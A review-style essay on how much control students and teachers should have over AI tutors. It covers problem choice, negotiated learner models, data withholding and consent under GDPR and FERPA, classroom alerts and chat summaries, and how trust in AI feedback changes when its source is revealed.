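Students can overrule a tutor by picking their own problems. Earlier research found that students who chose all their problems learned less than students whose tutor chose for them. In one classroom study with an equation tutor, 34% of the problems students picked were of a type they had already mastered. Students in that study couldn't see the tutor's estimates of their mastery.

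Long and Aleven tested a version of Lynnette in which students and the software shared control. Students chose a level and how long to practise it, and the software picked each equation. The software also coached students on their choices. It included a tutorial on when to stop practising a level (once they had mastered it), displayed messages praising or questioning each choice, and prompted students to review their choices after every fifth problem. The experiment involved 294 students in five US middle schools. Within each class, the researchers randomly assigned students to this version or one in which the software made every choice. Both versions showed students their progress towards mastery.

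The students who shared control gained 0.30 SD more than the other group. But most students had scored so high on the first test that they had little room to improve, and the two groups together made no significant progress. Among students who began with lower scores, the advantage was 0.37 SD, but the evidence for it was weaker (p = 0.065).

Better problem choices can't explain the result, because the students chose almost exactly what the software would have chosen. Only 1.4% of their problems were at a level they had already mastered. The coaching may have made them think harder about their work, or they may have tried harder because the choice was theirs. In a second phase, the researchers removed the coaching but let some students keep the choice, and those students learned no more than students under system control. The second phase had fewer and harder lessons, so this isn't conclusive,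 but it suggests that the coaching mattered more than the choice.

Teachers were also in the room and sometimes told students to work on the newly unlocked levels. A student choosing alone at home would have less guidance and might make worse choices.

The Python experiment in which more choice raised motivation but not scores is a second test, this time with adults. Xie, Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Informing Agency in Self-Directed Online Learning Environments*, had 79 novices each use one of three versions of the course for a week. Two versions gave learners free choice, and in the third the software chose each new exercise. The typical learner completed all 43 exercises with free choice and 29 under system control. Median test scores, out of 39.5, were 23.5 and 23.0 in the two groups with free choice and 21.8 under system control.

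The extra exercises therefore produced no clear gain. But with so few participants, the experiment can't rule out a difference of up to 5 points, or roughly half a standard deviation, in either direction between system control and free choice without recommendations.

The study also shows why learners might reasonably reject a system's advice. The course used a form of Bayesian knowledge tracing, and the researchers had only about 15 responses to work from when they set its values by expert review. Some learners complained that the recommendations jumped too far ahead. One high scorer followed them until she met "if" statements before learning how to write them, then went back to taking the topics in order. A low scorer with the same freedom got lost and wished the software had just given her the next lesson.

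Giving students some control, but not full control, may suit more of them. *AIED's Unfinished Mission* cites an experiment with a learning game in which students with a moderate amount of choice learned more than those with none or a lot. The quality of the system's choices also matters. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that software improved results by tailoring the order of problems to each student. The students spent more time and effort on each problem, though they didn't complete more of them. A student who swaps the software's choice for an easier problem could lose that benefit while appearing to do just as much work.

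### Does explaining the estimate lead to better choices?

Borchers, Ooge and colleagues (2025), in *How Learner Control and Explainable Learning Analytics on Skill Mastery*, showed six US middle-school students mock-ups of a practice app based on Lynnette. Depending on the version, the software chose the next problem, the student chose the skill, or the student chose the problem. Bars showed how close the student was to mastering each skill. A "what-if" display showed how the bars would move if they got everything wrong, everything right or performed as usual.

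The students often wanted to practise their weakest skills when they saw only the bars, but with the what-if display they were more drawn to skills they had nearly mastered, because they could see how soon they would finish. Several also wanted to avoid any fall in their bars, and one said that after seeing a predicted fall she might never choose that skill again.

This could become awkward under the formula. The 14-year-old is at 0.80 in one skill and 0.12 in another. In the first, a right answer would take her to 0.95 and a wrong one to 0.40. In the second, a right answer would take her to 0.43 and a wrong one only to 0.11. A student who wants to finish would pick the first skill, and one who fears losses would pick the second. One of the six students wrongly worried that a low score could fall a long way. None of these motives has much to do with which skill she most needs to practise.

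All six students interviewed about the mock-ups wanted some control, though some also wanted recommendations or feared they would choose badly. One wanted the tutor to step in if she picked problems as easy as 1 + 1. Another would have let the software choose on good maths days. Six interviews about mock-ups can't show how common these reactions are, and the researchers didn't measure learning.

### Editing the model or arguing with it

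Choosing a different problem doesn't change the system's estimate of what the student knows. An open learner model can let the student challenge that estimate. *Negotiated learner modelling to maintain today's learner models* (Bull, 2016) describes several kinds of open learner model that allow this, which differ mainly in who has the final say.

| Kind of model | What the student can do | Who has the final say |
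|---|---|---|
| Editable | Change the estimate directly | Student |
| Open to persuasion | Ask for a change and answer extra questions to support it | System |
| Open to extra evidence | Add her own assessment to the other data | Whoever sets the weights |
| Negotiated | Challenge, explain, offer evidence or compromise | Neither; the aim is agreement |

Editing the system's judgement is most useful when the student knows something the software couldn't have recorded. ELM-ART, a tutor for the programming language LISP, lets learners declare that they already know a concept, for instance from an earlier course. Without that option, an experienced programmer would have to demonstrate this knowledge one exercise at a time.

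Students correct some kinds of error better than others, though. In one experiment, the researcher secretly put false entries into participants' models. Most participants corrected the misconceptions they didn't have, but none correctly fixed the false entries about what they knew. Many students also seem not to want to make the final decision. When students could try editing, persuading and negotiating, many were less comfortable with direct control than with a system that decided on the changes they proposed.

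Mr Collins, an early negotiated student model, keeps separate records of the system's estimate of a student's knowledge and the student's own confidence in it. The student and the system can each challenge the other's record, ask for an explanation or suggest a compromise. If they still disagree, the program keeps both records. This represents the disagreement accurately, but the software can set only one problem next, so somebody still has to decide which record it will use.

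The third kind in the table could include the teacher. The Next-TELL model combines assessments from teachers, students, classmates and software, and lists the source and weight of each piece of evidence. A student could see that her teacher's opinion counted for more than her own. Whoever chose the weights would have decided in advance whose opinion prevailed in many disagreements.

### Does negotiation make anyone more accurate?

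Kerly and Bull (2008), in *Children's Interactions with Inspectable and Negotiated Learner Models*, tested negotiation with 25 British children aged 10 and 11. The children answered questions on six science topics and rated their confidence in each. All could see the system's assessment beside their own and change their own rating. About half could also discuss the differences with a chatbot, which could explain its assessment or set more questions. Both groups could interpret the system's assessment, so the experiment compared seeing it with also being able to argue about it.

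At first, a typical child disagreed with the system on about four of the six topics. After two hours over two sessions, children with the chatbot had resolved an average of 3.2 disagreements, compared with 1.5 for the others. The gap between the children's ratings and the system's also shrank three times as much in the chatbot group (1.35 against 0.45, on a scale with a maximum of 6).

Kerly and Bull describe this as better self-assessment, but they measured only whether the child's assessment agreed with the system's. A child who gave in when the system was wrong was therefore counted as having improved. The chatbot made giving in easy, since the first option it offered was for the child to change her belief to match the system's assessment. To change the system's assessment, she had to answer more questions.

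The children with the chatbot also answered fewer questions, 35 on average compared with 51, so the system had less evidence about them. Their self-assessments may well have become more accurate, because the children were asked to reconsider them. To find out, the researchers would have needed a separate test at the end, marked by someone who hadn't seen either set of ratings. That test would also have shown whether negotiation had made the system's estimates more accurate.

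Few researchers have added negotiation between student and system to working tutoring systems. Thomson and Mitrovic (2010) did so in *Preliminary Evaluation of a Negotiable Student Model in a Constraint-Based ITS*, and noted how rare such models were. Chatbots can now negotiate with students far more easily, but a more persuasive chatbot might also talk more students out of a correct view of themselves.

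### Free override, a stated reason, or consent

A school that allows overrides still has to decide how easy to make them. It could let the teacher or the student overrule the estimate freely, require a reason, or require the other's consent. I know of no experiment that compares the three, but related evidence gives some idea of their strengths.

Letting people override the system without giving a reason is quick and respects their judgement. It works best where a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse. A student who wants three more equations after the system's estimate of her mastery reaches 0.95 risks wasting a few minutes, so there is little reason to make her justify it. Skipping a topic is riskier, because she may not discover the gap until a later unit depends on it.

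Requiring a reason makes the override a little slower but leaves a useful record. Israni and colleagues had to work out from timing and classmates' progress why teachers had moved students. If the software had asked teachers to choose between "already knows this", "needs to catch up" and "exam topic", the researchers could have estimated the effect of each. Schools could also use the record to check teachers' judgement. If most of the students marked "already knows this" fail the next unit, teachers are probably misjudging what students know. However, busy people may click whichever reason comes first.

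A short test can serve as a student's reason for overruling the system. Suppose the 14-year-old says that she copied the wrong line but understands the method, and the software lets her skip the practice if she gets two of three new equations right. With the values used earlier, about 97% of students who have the skill would pass, along with about 10% of those who don't. Requiring all three would fail almost everyone who lacks the skill, but also 27% of those who have it.

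Passing two out of three would raise the probability that a student has the skill from 0.12 to only about 0.55. If her explanation is believable enough to return the probability to 0.50 first, passing would raise it to 0.90. So the software can check her answers, but someone has to judge the explanation, and her teacher is usually the best person to do it.

Requiring consent gives the most protection but takes the most time. If each of 28 students asked to skip something once in a lesson, and each request took the teacher 30 seconds, the requests would take 14 minutes. That is too long if students have to ask every time they choose a problem, but reasonable if they ask only to skip a whole unit. Consent could also protect students from their teachers, since in Cognitive Tutor a student could be moved on without being asked.

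But a rule that requires consent also needs a rule for when the other person refuses. If nothing changes without agreement, the software's estimate stays in place whenever the teacher and student disagree, even if neither believes it. When a class has to start a new unit together, it would be better to let the teacher's decision stand, record the student's objection, and have the software return to the unfinished skill the following week.

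## Should students be able to withhold their learning data?

A student who thinks her mastery estimate is unfair may want to keep it from her teacher, or stop the software from calculating it, rather than argue about it. She could refuse to let the software keep any record of her work, let it keep a record but not share it with her teacher, or let her teacher see a summary but not the working or chats behind it.

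| What the student refuses | Cost to the system | Cost to the teacher | Cost to the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collection | It can check the current line but can't estimate mastery or adapt | She has to look over the student's shoulder | Her problems and hints ignore her earlier mistakes |
| Sharing with the teacher | Almost none | The student disappears from the dashboard | Her teacher may not come unless she asks |
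| Sharing more than a summary | It has to write the summary, and may get it wrong | She knows the student is stuck, but not that she wrote 3x = 25 | Her teacher's help may be less exact |

Lynnette could still flag 3x = 25 as wrong without keeping any record, because checking a line requires only the line and the equation. But it couldn't connect that error with the two that followed, so it couldn't produce the estimate of 0.12 and would have no basis for choosing different problems. The software's makers would also lose some of the data they use to set values such as the chance of a slip. This might affect those values if hundreds of students refused, though not if only one did.

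The best choice for a student depends on whether she distrusts her teacher, the software company, or both. Keeping the data from her teacher may spare her some embarrassment, but the company still holds the full record and could expose it in a breach. Refusing to let the software collect the data protects her from both, but she gives up most of what makes the software useful.

### What do students want to control?

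Vincoli, Scholz and Nagashima (2026), in *I Think I Would Rather Decide What to Do*, interviewed 16 students aged 12 to 18 from German secondary schools. AI-based learning tools were still rare in those schools, so the researchers showed each student eight storyboards about an imaginary classroom. The storyboards covered four kinds of control:

- **Data:** what the software collects and who sees it.
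- **Content:** which problems the student works on, and how many.
- **Help and feedback:** how much help she gets, and whether she or the software starts it.
- **Orchestration:** whether she works with other students, and with whom.

For each kind, one storyboard gave the student full control and another gave it to the AI, and each had a good ending and a bad one. In one story, a student chooses homework on a topic she already knows. The test covers that topic in the good ending but not in the bad one. Although the storyboards contrasted student control with AI control, the students often brought up their teachers as well.

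The students most wanted control over their data. One said that the data "is what I am", and others expected monitoring to make them anxious about every mistake. They were most willing to give up choosing tasks, because they thought many students would pick easy ones to save time. They were divided on help. Some liked the idea of a tutor that notices every problem, while others thought that only a person can see whether an explanation has worked. They were happy for AI to organise group work but doubted that it could understand who gets on with whom. They wanted teachers to have the final say on anything the AI recommended, because teachers know them better.

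Students who want control over their data don't necessarily want to hide it. One of the students most worried about being judged also thought that a teacher who saw where the class was struggling could help more. Nagashima, Siegrist and colleagues (2026) report in *Mind the Trust Gap* that students were generally willing to let their own teachers see their data, but not parents or classmates. The students' ages and school years match in the two papers, so the papers almost certainly describe the same 16 interviews and can't confirm each other.

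Sixteen volunteers can't show how common these views are. The researchers recruited them through schools and earlier contacts, and four of them named no AI tool they had used. They were reacting to extreme cases shown in a drawing, and might feel differently after a month with a real dashboard. Vincoli and colleagues also note that German attitudes to privacy may have influenced the answers.

A larger survey suggests that students' willingness to share depends heavily on the kind of data. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Help Me, But Don't Track Me*, asked 330 students at three Chinese secondary schools which data an AI maths tutor could use. About three-quarters would share their solving steps (74.5%) and their common mistakes (73.0%), and 55.2% would share how long they had been stuck. Only 34.8% would share whether they were paying attention, and 8.5% would share nothing on the list.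 The question was about software, so the students might have answered differently about a teacher. The 369 participants in *A decade later* were also particularly unwilling to share data from emotion detection and gaze tracking.

These results suggest that a single setting for all data would suit few students. Most seem willing to let software record their algebra work, but far fewer want it to record their faces or their attention.

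### The alerts that teachers like and students don't

The clearest evidence that teachers and students disagree comes from the United States. In *Designing for Complementarity*, Holstein, McLaren and Aleven worked with 10 teachers and 14 students from middle schools, all of whom had used adaptive learning software. The participants rated ideas for classroom tools, saw how earlier participants had reacted, and added their own ideas, bringing the total to 24.

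One of the teachers' favourite ideas was a live alert when a student was frustrated, misbehaving or doing unusually well. Students liked the software telling a teacher that they needed help, but one called alerts about emotions "really creepy", and another saw alerts about misbehaviour as the AI informing on them. In response, students proposed that the software should ask their permission, case by case, before showing a teacher certain kinds of information. This became the students' favourite idea, and teachers generally agreed with it for information about emotions.

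Teachers and students both disliked letting students hide all their learning data. A student had suggested it, but it was the teachers' least favourite idea and the students' third least favourite. One student argued that nobody should have a blanket right to hide when they were "really, really struggling".

Students and teachers disagreed more about when the software should alert the teacher. Students liked a design in which the software first suggests that a stuck student ask for help, and alerts the teacher only if the student ignores the suggestion and is still stuck a few minutes later. Some teachers wanted to know immediately. One suggested a compromise in which the software immediately notifies the teacher that it advised the student to ask for help and that the student did something else. The teacher would then know about the problem without having to walk over right away.

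Students disliked a teacher's idea of notifying them whenever the software alerted their teacher, and one said it would make her "really anxious" if she had no say in it. The German students, however, wanted to know what the software shares and with whom. A school can meet both preferences by explaining its data-sharing rules at the start of the school year and not notifying students of each alert.

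Even a helpful alert can embarrass a student, because the rest of the class sees the teacher coming. Partly for this reason, the university students in *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education* (2026) reacted badly when AI monitoring triggered some kinds of help that they found acceptable in themselves. A German teacher in Nagashima and colleagues' study suggested walking around and talking to everyone from time to time, so that a visit doesn't single anyone out. Holstein and colleagues' participants liked an "invisible hand raise", which lets a student ask for help without classmates noticing, but some of the German teachers found that kind of request artificial.

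The German students' wish for teachers to have the final say may also be hard to satisfy. When Holstein and colleagues proposed that teachers settle disputes between students and the software over mastery estimates, students liked the idea, but it was among the teachers' least favourite ideas. One teacher said, "I would just trust the tutor on this one". Students may be counting on teachers to check the software when some teachers don't have time or don't want to.

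### Summaries instead of chat logs

A chat with an AI tutor can reveal much more than a list of right and wrong answers, because students type half-formed ideas and sometimes personal matters. Ma, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions*, tried to give instructors useful information from these chats without exposing the rest. In their system, a second AI reads the conversation after the tutoring session ends and writes a short report for the instructor. The report covers the kinds of question the student asked, her main difficulties and possible risks, such as asking only for answers. By default, the instructor can't open the chat.

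Six university instructors and eight students tried the prototype dashboard in a three-hour workshop. The dashboard contained reports on 230 sessions by 22 students in a 2024 programming course, whose names had been replaced. All six instructors agreed that the dashboard was trustworthy. Five rated its privacy 4 out of 5, and the sixth rated it 5. The students in the workshop were comfortable with what it showed, giving an average rating of 4.25 out of 5.

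Students were happy to share an overall summary, the concepts they had asked about, and the topics they found difficult. They were less willing to share the exact conversation. One also wanted to keep private the number of questions they had asked, in case the instructor thought it was too many, and another their wrong hypotheses. One student warned that using the summaries as evidence of plagiarism in grading would set teachers and students against each other and discourage students from using the AI.

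The prototype already breaches at least one of these limits, since it shows instructors how many messages a session contained. Its warnings about copying also resemble the evidence of plagiarism that worried the student. Ma and colleagues call these warnings indicators rather than verdicts, but an instructor who has seen one can't easily forget it when marking the essay.

The instructors' trust is weak evidence that the summaries were accurate, because the instructors couldn't compare the summaries with the chats. One instructor asked for the option to see details for students at risk, and another suggested letting students choose how much to show. The workshop also couldn't show whether students ask fewer questions when they know that an AI is summarising their chats for their instructor. Researchers would have to test this by using the dashboard in a real course, with a comparison group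 whose sessions produce no report.

A summary also gives the software some of the teacher's power to interpret what a student did. If the second AI writes that a student "relied on direct answers" when she was checking her own solution, neither she nor the teacher can easily correct it. It would help to show students every report before the teacher sees it and give them space to reply. Several students in the workshop also thought the summaries would be useful to them.

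Schoolteachers seem to want much the same arrangement. In *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026), they preferred alerts and summaries, with the option to open a particular chat when something was wrong. One teacher expected parents to object to constant monitoring. But in *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* (2026), teachers regarded the ability to see and monitor students' AI chats as a condition for using such tools. If a school promised complete secrecy, its teachers might stop assigning the chatbot.

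### Who says no when they have a choice?

Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Disparities in Students' Propensity to Consent to Learning Analytics*, emailed 4,000 students at the University of Michigan to ask, hypothetically, whether they would let the university use their data for learning analytics. Half the students were invited to opt in and the other half to opt out.

Only 272 of the 4,000 students (6.8%) answered, and 72.4% of those agreed to share their data. The low response matters more than the high rate of agreement, because a real policy needs a default for students who don't answer. Whoever chooses that default has far more influence over the data than the students who answer. Requiring consent would have yielded data on 5% of the opt-in group, where 101 of 2,000 students agreed, while including everyone who didn't refuse would have yielded data on 98% of the opt-out group, where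 47 of 2,000 refused.

The students who replied weren't representative of those emailed. Women replied more often than men (166 versus 106, from equal numbers of emails), and about 9% of white students replied, compared with 4% of Black students. Among those who replied, rates of agreement didn't clearly differ by gender or ethnicity, but only 28 Black students answered, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

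Across both versions of the email, including only students who said yes would capture data from 6.4% of white students and 2.5% of Black students. Excluding only those who said no would keep about 98% of both groups. In this study, at least, requiring students to opt in would skew the data much more than letting them opt out. The headline of the University of Michigan School of Information's *Women, Black students may opt out of sharing learning data* (2021) overstates the results, since there was a difference in who answered but no clear difference in who refused.

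When some students withhold their data, the remaining data can be skewed in ways that harm students who didn't opt out. A Michigan researcher argued in Inside Higher Ed that when a student opts out, support tools become less accurate for similar students. For example, if most of the students who agree to share their data learn quickly, the makers of tutoring software would set the chance of learning from each attempt too high, and the software would move slower students on too soon.

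Withholding data can also count against a student. *I Prefer not to Say* (2022) shows that a model trained with optional data may be unfair to people who withhold it. For example, if weaker students usually withhold their data, the model may treat missing data as a sign of weakness and give an undeserved warning to a strong student who withheld hers for privacy.

None of this is a decisive argument against choice. Florian Schaub, one of the Michigan researchers, said he still thought students should have a choice, but universities would need to adjust their models carefully. Trust also seems to matter. The best predictors of whether students agreed were their trust in the university, their worries about how much it collects, and their comfort with instructors using the data.

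### Do students know what they are accepting?

None of the studies here counted how many students read a privacy notice before accepting it, but indirect evidence suggests that many don't know what they have agreed to. Dowell and Greenhalgh (2025), in *Information Flow Solipsism in Canvas*, report that students are often unclear about what a course website such as Canvas collects and who can see it. Tsai, Whitelock-Wainwright and Gašević surveyed 674 students at a UK university to look for gaps between the privacy students want and what they expect or choose in practice.

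Even a one-question email about data sharing can confuse people. Among Li and colleagues' respondents, 67% agreed to share their data under the opt-out wording and 78% under the opt-in wording. Li and colleagues report no statistical difference (p = 0.39), but the counts in their paper give a p-value of about 0.04. Confusion may explain part of the gap, because one university student clicked "yes" to share her data when "yes" meant opting out. A 14-year-old is therefore unlikely to understand much of a ten-page policy.

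Sepp (2025), in *Towards More Transparency in Learning Analytics*, found that giving university students more information made them more aware of what data their institution collects. *Data sharing in learning analytics* (2025) found that people's willingness to share data depended on the context and changed after they discussed it in a group. A student deciding alone while trying to log in may therefore choose differently than she would after ten minutes' discussion in class.

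### Which rights let a student or parent object?

Under the GDPR, a school needs a legal basis for using a student's data, and consent is only one of several. Consent must be free, which means the student can refuse without suffering for it. She can also withdraw it at any time. According to the GDPR's preamble, consent is unlikely to be free where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly if the organisation asking is a public authority.

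State schools hold power over their students. A 14-year-old has to attend, she can't choose another algebra class, and the teacher who wants her data also marks her work. In 2019 Sweden's data protection authority fined the municipality of Skellefteå after one of its schools used facial recognition to register 22 students' attendance. The students' parents or guardians had consented, but the authority held that the consent wasn't valid because of the imbalance of power.

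Jones, in *Learning analytics and higher education*, argues that universities should ask for informed consent, because privacy means control over information about oneself. This argument is stronger for adults, who chose their course and can sometimes leave it, though a master's student who must use a particular platform to pass has little choice.

State schools often rely on their public task as the legal basis for using student data, and private schools may rely on their legitimate interests. In both cases, a student has the right to object under Article 21 of the GDPR, giving reasons that relate to her own situation. The school must then stop using the data unless it can show compelling grounds that outweigh her interests or needs the data for a legal claim. While it decides, she can ask it to restrict its use of the data. If a law requires the school to keep a record, such as attendance,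 the right to object doesn't apply to that record.

These rights belong to the student, but parents usually exercise them for younger children, and national law largely determines when a teenager can act for herself. A parent might object to a tutor the student likes, or agree to monitoring the student hates. In England and Wales, a school needs a parent's written consent before it uses a pupil's fingerprints or face for identification, and the pupil can refuse even if the parent consents. The school must then offer an alternative, such as a card for buying lunch.

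That last requirement probably protects students more than the signature does. For a maths tutor, it would mean offering a version that stores no record, or equivalent work on paper, without any loss of marks. FERPA, the US federal law on student records, is weaker on this point. It lets parents, or students once they turn 18 or enter college, inspect the records and ask for corrections, but gives them no general right to stop a school from collecting data.

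### The teacher's reply

Teachers have a strong argument against letting students withhold data, because they can't help with a struggle they can't see. A German teacher in Nagashima and colleagues' study expected weaker students in particular to withhold their data, which would make the overview useless. The Lumilo smart-glasses experiment supports part of this argument, since live data led teachers to spend more time with weaker students, who then learned more. Students who are lost also may not know what to ask, which is why one student in Holstein and colleagues' research liked automatic alerts.

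Hidden data could also mislead a teacher about the whole class. Suppose again that 19 of 28 students get the first line wrong, and that 12 of those 19 hide their data, along with one of the nine who got it right. The dashboard then shows seven wrong answers out of 15. The problem appears to affect less than half the class, so the teacher may help a few students one by one when she should explain the step again to everybody.

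An anonymous count of all 28 students' mistakes would correct this, although in a small group the teacher could easily guess who had made which mistakes. The reply is strongest for the one student who is badly lost, because the count wouldn't identify that student.

The claim that weaker students hide their data is a teacher's untested prediction. It would be easy to test in a school where students could keep data from their teacher but not from the software. Researchers could compare the software's mastery estimates for students who hide their data and those who share it, without identifying the students to the teacher. If the students who hide their data are no weaker than the rest, the argument for compulsory sharing becomes much less convincing.

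If the teacher is right, a delay may be better than secrecy or constant monitoring. The software could keep a student's errors private for the first five minutes, suggest that she ask for help, and then tell the teacher only that the student is stuck and on what kind of problem. The student would have time to recover by herself, and the teacher would still find out during the lesson. The teacher's reply justifies that much sharing in a compulsory class, but not reporting whether the student looked frustrated or what she asked a chatbot at home.

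## Does human control lead students and teachers to trust AI feedback?

Students in several studies wanted teachers to have the final say over AI, so they may well trust AI feedback more when a teacher is in charge of it. That would be an improvement only if the feedback is trustworthy.

### More trust and well-placed trust

Suppose the 14-year-old turns 3x + 5 = 20 into 3x = 25. The AI might correctly tell her to go back and subtract 5 from both sides, or wrongly tell her that the line is correct and that she should now divide by 3. She can accept or reject the comment in either case.

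| | She accepts it | She rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Good comment | She corrects the line | She keeps her mistake |
| Bad comment | She builds on her mistake | She looks at the line again |

A student or teacher's trust in AI feedback is well placed if they accept good comments and reject bad ones. *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (2026) calls this trust calibration, which means deciding what to trust, what to verify and when to reject the AI's advice.

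A survey that asks students how much they trust the AI can't measure whether they accept good comments and reject bad ones. Suppose a student gets 20 comments in a term, 16 good and four bad. She accepts 15 of the good ones and one of the bad ones, so she makes the right decision 18 times. If the school labels every comment "checked by your teacher", she may trust them more and accept all 20, but then she is right only 16 times. The label would help her if her teacher had really checked the comments and corrected three of the bad ones, because accepting all 20 would then make her right 19 times.

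### Before and after the reveal

Most experiments on trust change what students believe about who wrote the feedback. One of the largest is *Who Gives Feedback Matters* (Nazaretsky et al., 2026), published in the Journal of Computer Assisted Learning. Glessmer (2025), in *Currently reading Nazaretsky et al. (2026)*, reports that 472 students from different disciplines and academic levels received two pieces of feedback on their own writing, one from a teacher and one from generative AI. Students rated both without knowing which was which, then rated them again after the researchers told them.

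In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026), students first rated feedback without knowing whether it came from a teacher or an AI, and most assumed that the better feedback came from the teacher. After they learned the source, their ratings of the teacher's feedback rose and their ratings of the AI's fell. The AI's ratings fell most for genuineness, meaning how authentic and sincere the feedback seemed. In *GenAI or Teacher?*, 73 university students rated the two kinds of feedback about equally until they learned the source, and then they also rated the teacher's feedback higher and the AI's lower.

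Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure in a smaller study, *Evaluating Trust in AI, Human, and Co-produced Feedback Among Undergraduate Students*. They analysed ratings from 82 psychology students at a UK university, who read comments on their own statistics assignments. The average genuineness rating of the AI's comments fell from 4.11 to 3.67 out of 5, while the average usefulness rating barely changed, from 4.12 to 4.03.

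The comments hadn't changed, so the reveal probably caused the drop, though students who rate the same text again straight after a reveal may also think that the researchers expect a different answer. The drop may be reasonable, because a student who learns that software wrote "I can see how hard you worked on this" has good reason to find it less sincere. Learning that software wrote a correct explanation of a statistical test is not a good reason to find it less useful, and on average these students' ratings of usefulness hardly fell.

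The students did judge the comments separately from their authors, though. Even after the reveal, they rated the teaching assistants' comments as less useful than the AI's (3.25 against 4.03) but the assistants themselves as more credible (4.18 against 3.28). Each assistant had about 30 students' work to mark, which may explain the weaker comments.

These experiments compared human and AI authors but did not give students or teachers the power to refuse or overrule the feedback. They therefore provide only indirect evidence of how much students value a human in control.

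### Does students' trust follow the quality of the feedback?

In *Quality counts?*, Ruwe and Kuklick (2026) varied the feedback's label and its quality separately. They told some of 173 university students that the feedback came from educators and others that it came from a large language model. Every student saw a basic version with an evaluation and a definition, and a fuller version that added worked examples and references to the text. Students rated the fuller feedback higher under either label. The language-model label made the provider seem less trustworthy, but the quality of the feedback seemed to matter more.

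This is good evidence that a label doesn't stop students from noticing quality, at least where the quality is easy to see. The weaker feedback was correct, though, and only lacked detail. Anyone can see that a comment has no worked example, but the 14-year-old would need to understand the equation to see that "now divide by 3" is bad advice. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the bottom row of the table.

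Students may also overlook good advice. Few of the 472 students in the journal study mentioned whether the feedback included advice on how to learn, although much of it did. About one in five commented on whether it identified and corrected mistakes. Glessmer interprets this as a lack of feedback literacy. If she is right, students' trust could depend heavily on how well the feedback corrects errors but hardly at all on the quality of its study advice.

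### A label for shared work

Zhang and colleagues also tested a third kind of feedback, co-produced by a person and an AI. Its genuineness rating barely changed when students learned that both had contributed (3.82 before and 3.84 after), and students found its source nearly as credible as the teaching assistants alone, at 4.04.

A teaching assistant wrote a comment, the AI model Claude assessed and rewrote it, and students saw the result without a human checking it. Since human checking can't explain the ratings, the label seems to have been enough, perhaps helped by students knowing that a person wrote the original comment.

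Students could hardly have told the versions apart by their wording. Before the reveal, 32 of the 82 students (39%) correctly picked the AI's comment from the three, when guessing would have given about 33%.

Unlike the study that used the label without any checking, the FeedbackWriter trial in Michigan had teaching assistants decide which AI suggestions to use. However, Lu and colleagues didn't measure trust or ask students what they thought of the feedback or of instructors using AI.

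Separating the effect of a teacher's check from the effect of being told about it would take four groups of students. Two groups would get AI comments that a teacher had checked, and two would get unchecked comments. Within each pair, only one group would see the label "checked by your teacher". If the label raised trust even for unchecked comments, schools would know that the label can't serve as evidence of quality. The researchers would have to deceive the group that saw the label on unchecked comments and tell them the truth afterwards.

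### What if students don't believe the label?

Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, ran an experiment with that kind of deception. They paid 148 adults (average age 37) to work through an online tutorial in creative coding. Claude wrote all the feedback, but the researchers told one group that it came from a human teaching assistant and the others that it came from an AI. The human-label group waited 60 seconds for each comment because people expect a human to be slower, and one of the AI groups waited just as long.

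Participants who believed their assistant was human spent 28% longer on the tasks than people who had waited equally long for feedback labelled as AI, but the difference did not pass the stricter statistical test the researchers had planned. Of the 50 people in the human-label group, 23 didn't believe the assistant was human. They spent less time on the tasks and wrote simpler programs than people who knew they had an AI assistant. Of these 23, 26% said they had skimmed the feedback, compared with 7 to 10% in the other groups.

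Time spent rose by 0.61 SD among believers and fell by 0.70 SD among disbelievers. Weighted by subgroup size, these changes roughly cancel out, so on average the human label had almost no effect on time. Belief was not randomly assigned, so the disbelievers may have been less interested for some other reason, although the two subgroups looked alike before the experiment.

Schools risk labelling AI feedback in a way that overstates how much the teacher checked it. Some teachers approve drafts by habit, and students who get 140 comments within an hour of handing in their homework will probably realise this. Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026), in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, found that people understand a statement about AI use as information about whether the teacher has reviewed the work. Nearly all of their 18 interviewees in Punjab, Pakistan, were teachers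 or administrators and only one was a student, but this is a natural way to understand such a statement. It would be safer to say what happened, for instance "AI wrote this comment and your teacher will look at a sample of them this week". Students might trust that less than "checked by your teacher", but they would know to read the comment critically.

### Worries about teachers who work with AI

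Even a teacher who takes her role seriously may lower students' trust. Han, Coghlan and colleagues (2025) explored this in *Who is Helping Whom?* by asking 65 current or recent university students from China and Australia to finish stories about classrooms that use AI. In these classrooms, the AI monitors students' behaviour and emotions, alerts the teacher to those who need help, and predicts how students will do.

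Participants generally expected teachers to keep authority over the AI and overrule it when it was wrong. In one story, a professor who can override the system notices that it gave a mediocre rating to a student with an impressive exam score. He investigates how the system reached that rating, asks the student for an explanation and considers reassessing the work.

In other stories the teacher still has the final say, but it doesn't protect the student:

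- A teacher sees a low prediction before getting to know the student, which one participant called a "verdict before trial".
- A professor has already decided not to raise a student's mark, and uses the system's data to justify the decision.
- A professor relies on the system to find students who need help, and loses the close contact he used to have with them.

Students trust a teacher's override partly because the teacher has a separate opinion. If the AI has already shaped that opinion, the teacher's agreement with the AI is not an independent check. The Greek teachers whose grades moved towards an incorrect proposed grade give this worry some support, and it is another reason for teachers to record their own judgement before they see the AI's.

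The stories also describe how monitoring could make its own data unreliable. Students who know that the AI reports to their teacher pretend to understand, look attentive and hide their real difficulties until they are home. They know that the data reflect this pretence, so they stop trusting any judgement based on the data. Some participants instead imagined students exaggerating their struggles to get the teacher to come over.

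These stories show what students can imagine but not how many would feel or behave this way, and Han and colleagues treat them as possible outcomes. The prompts also described face and emotion recognition, which is far more intrusive than a log of algebra steps. Vu and colleagues offer some evidence from real tutoring. In their experiment, 27 programming students had two text-chat sessions, one with a tutor they believed was human and one with a tutor they believed was an AI, but the same person wrote the replies in both. Ratings of the two tutors didn't differ significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. In interviews, some students said a human's presence motivated them, while others felt pressure to avoid mistakes or not to ask too many questions.

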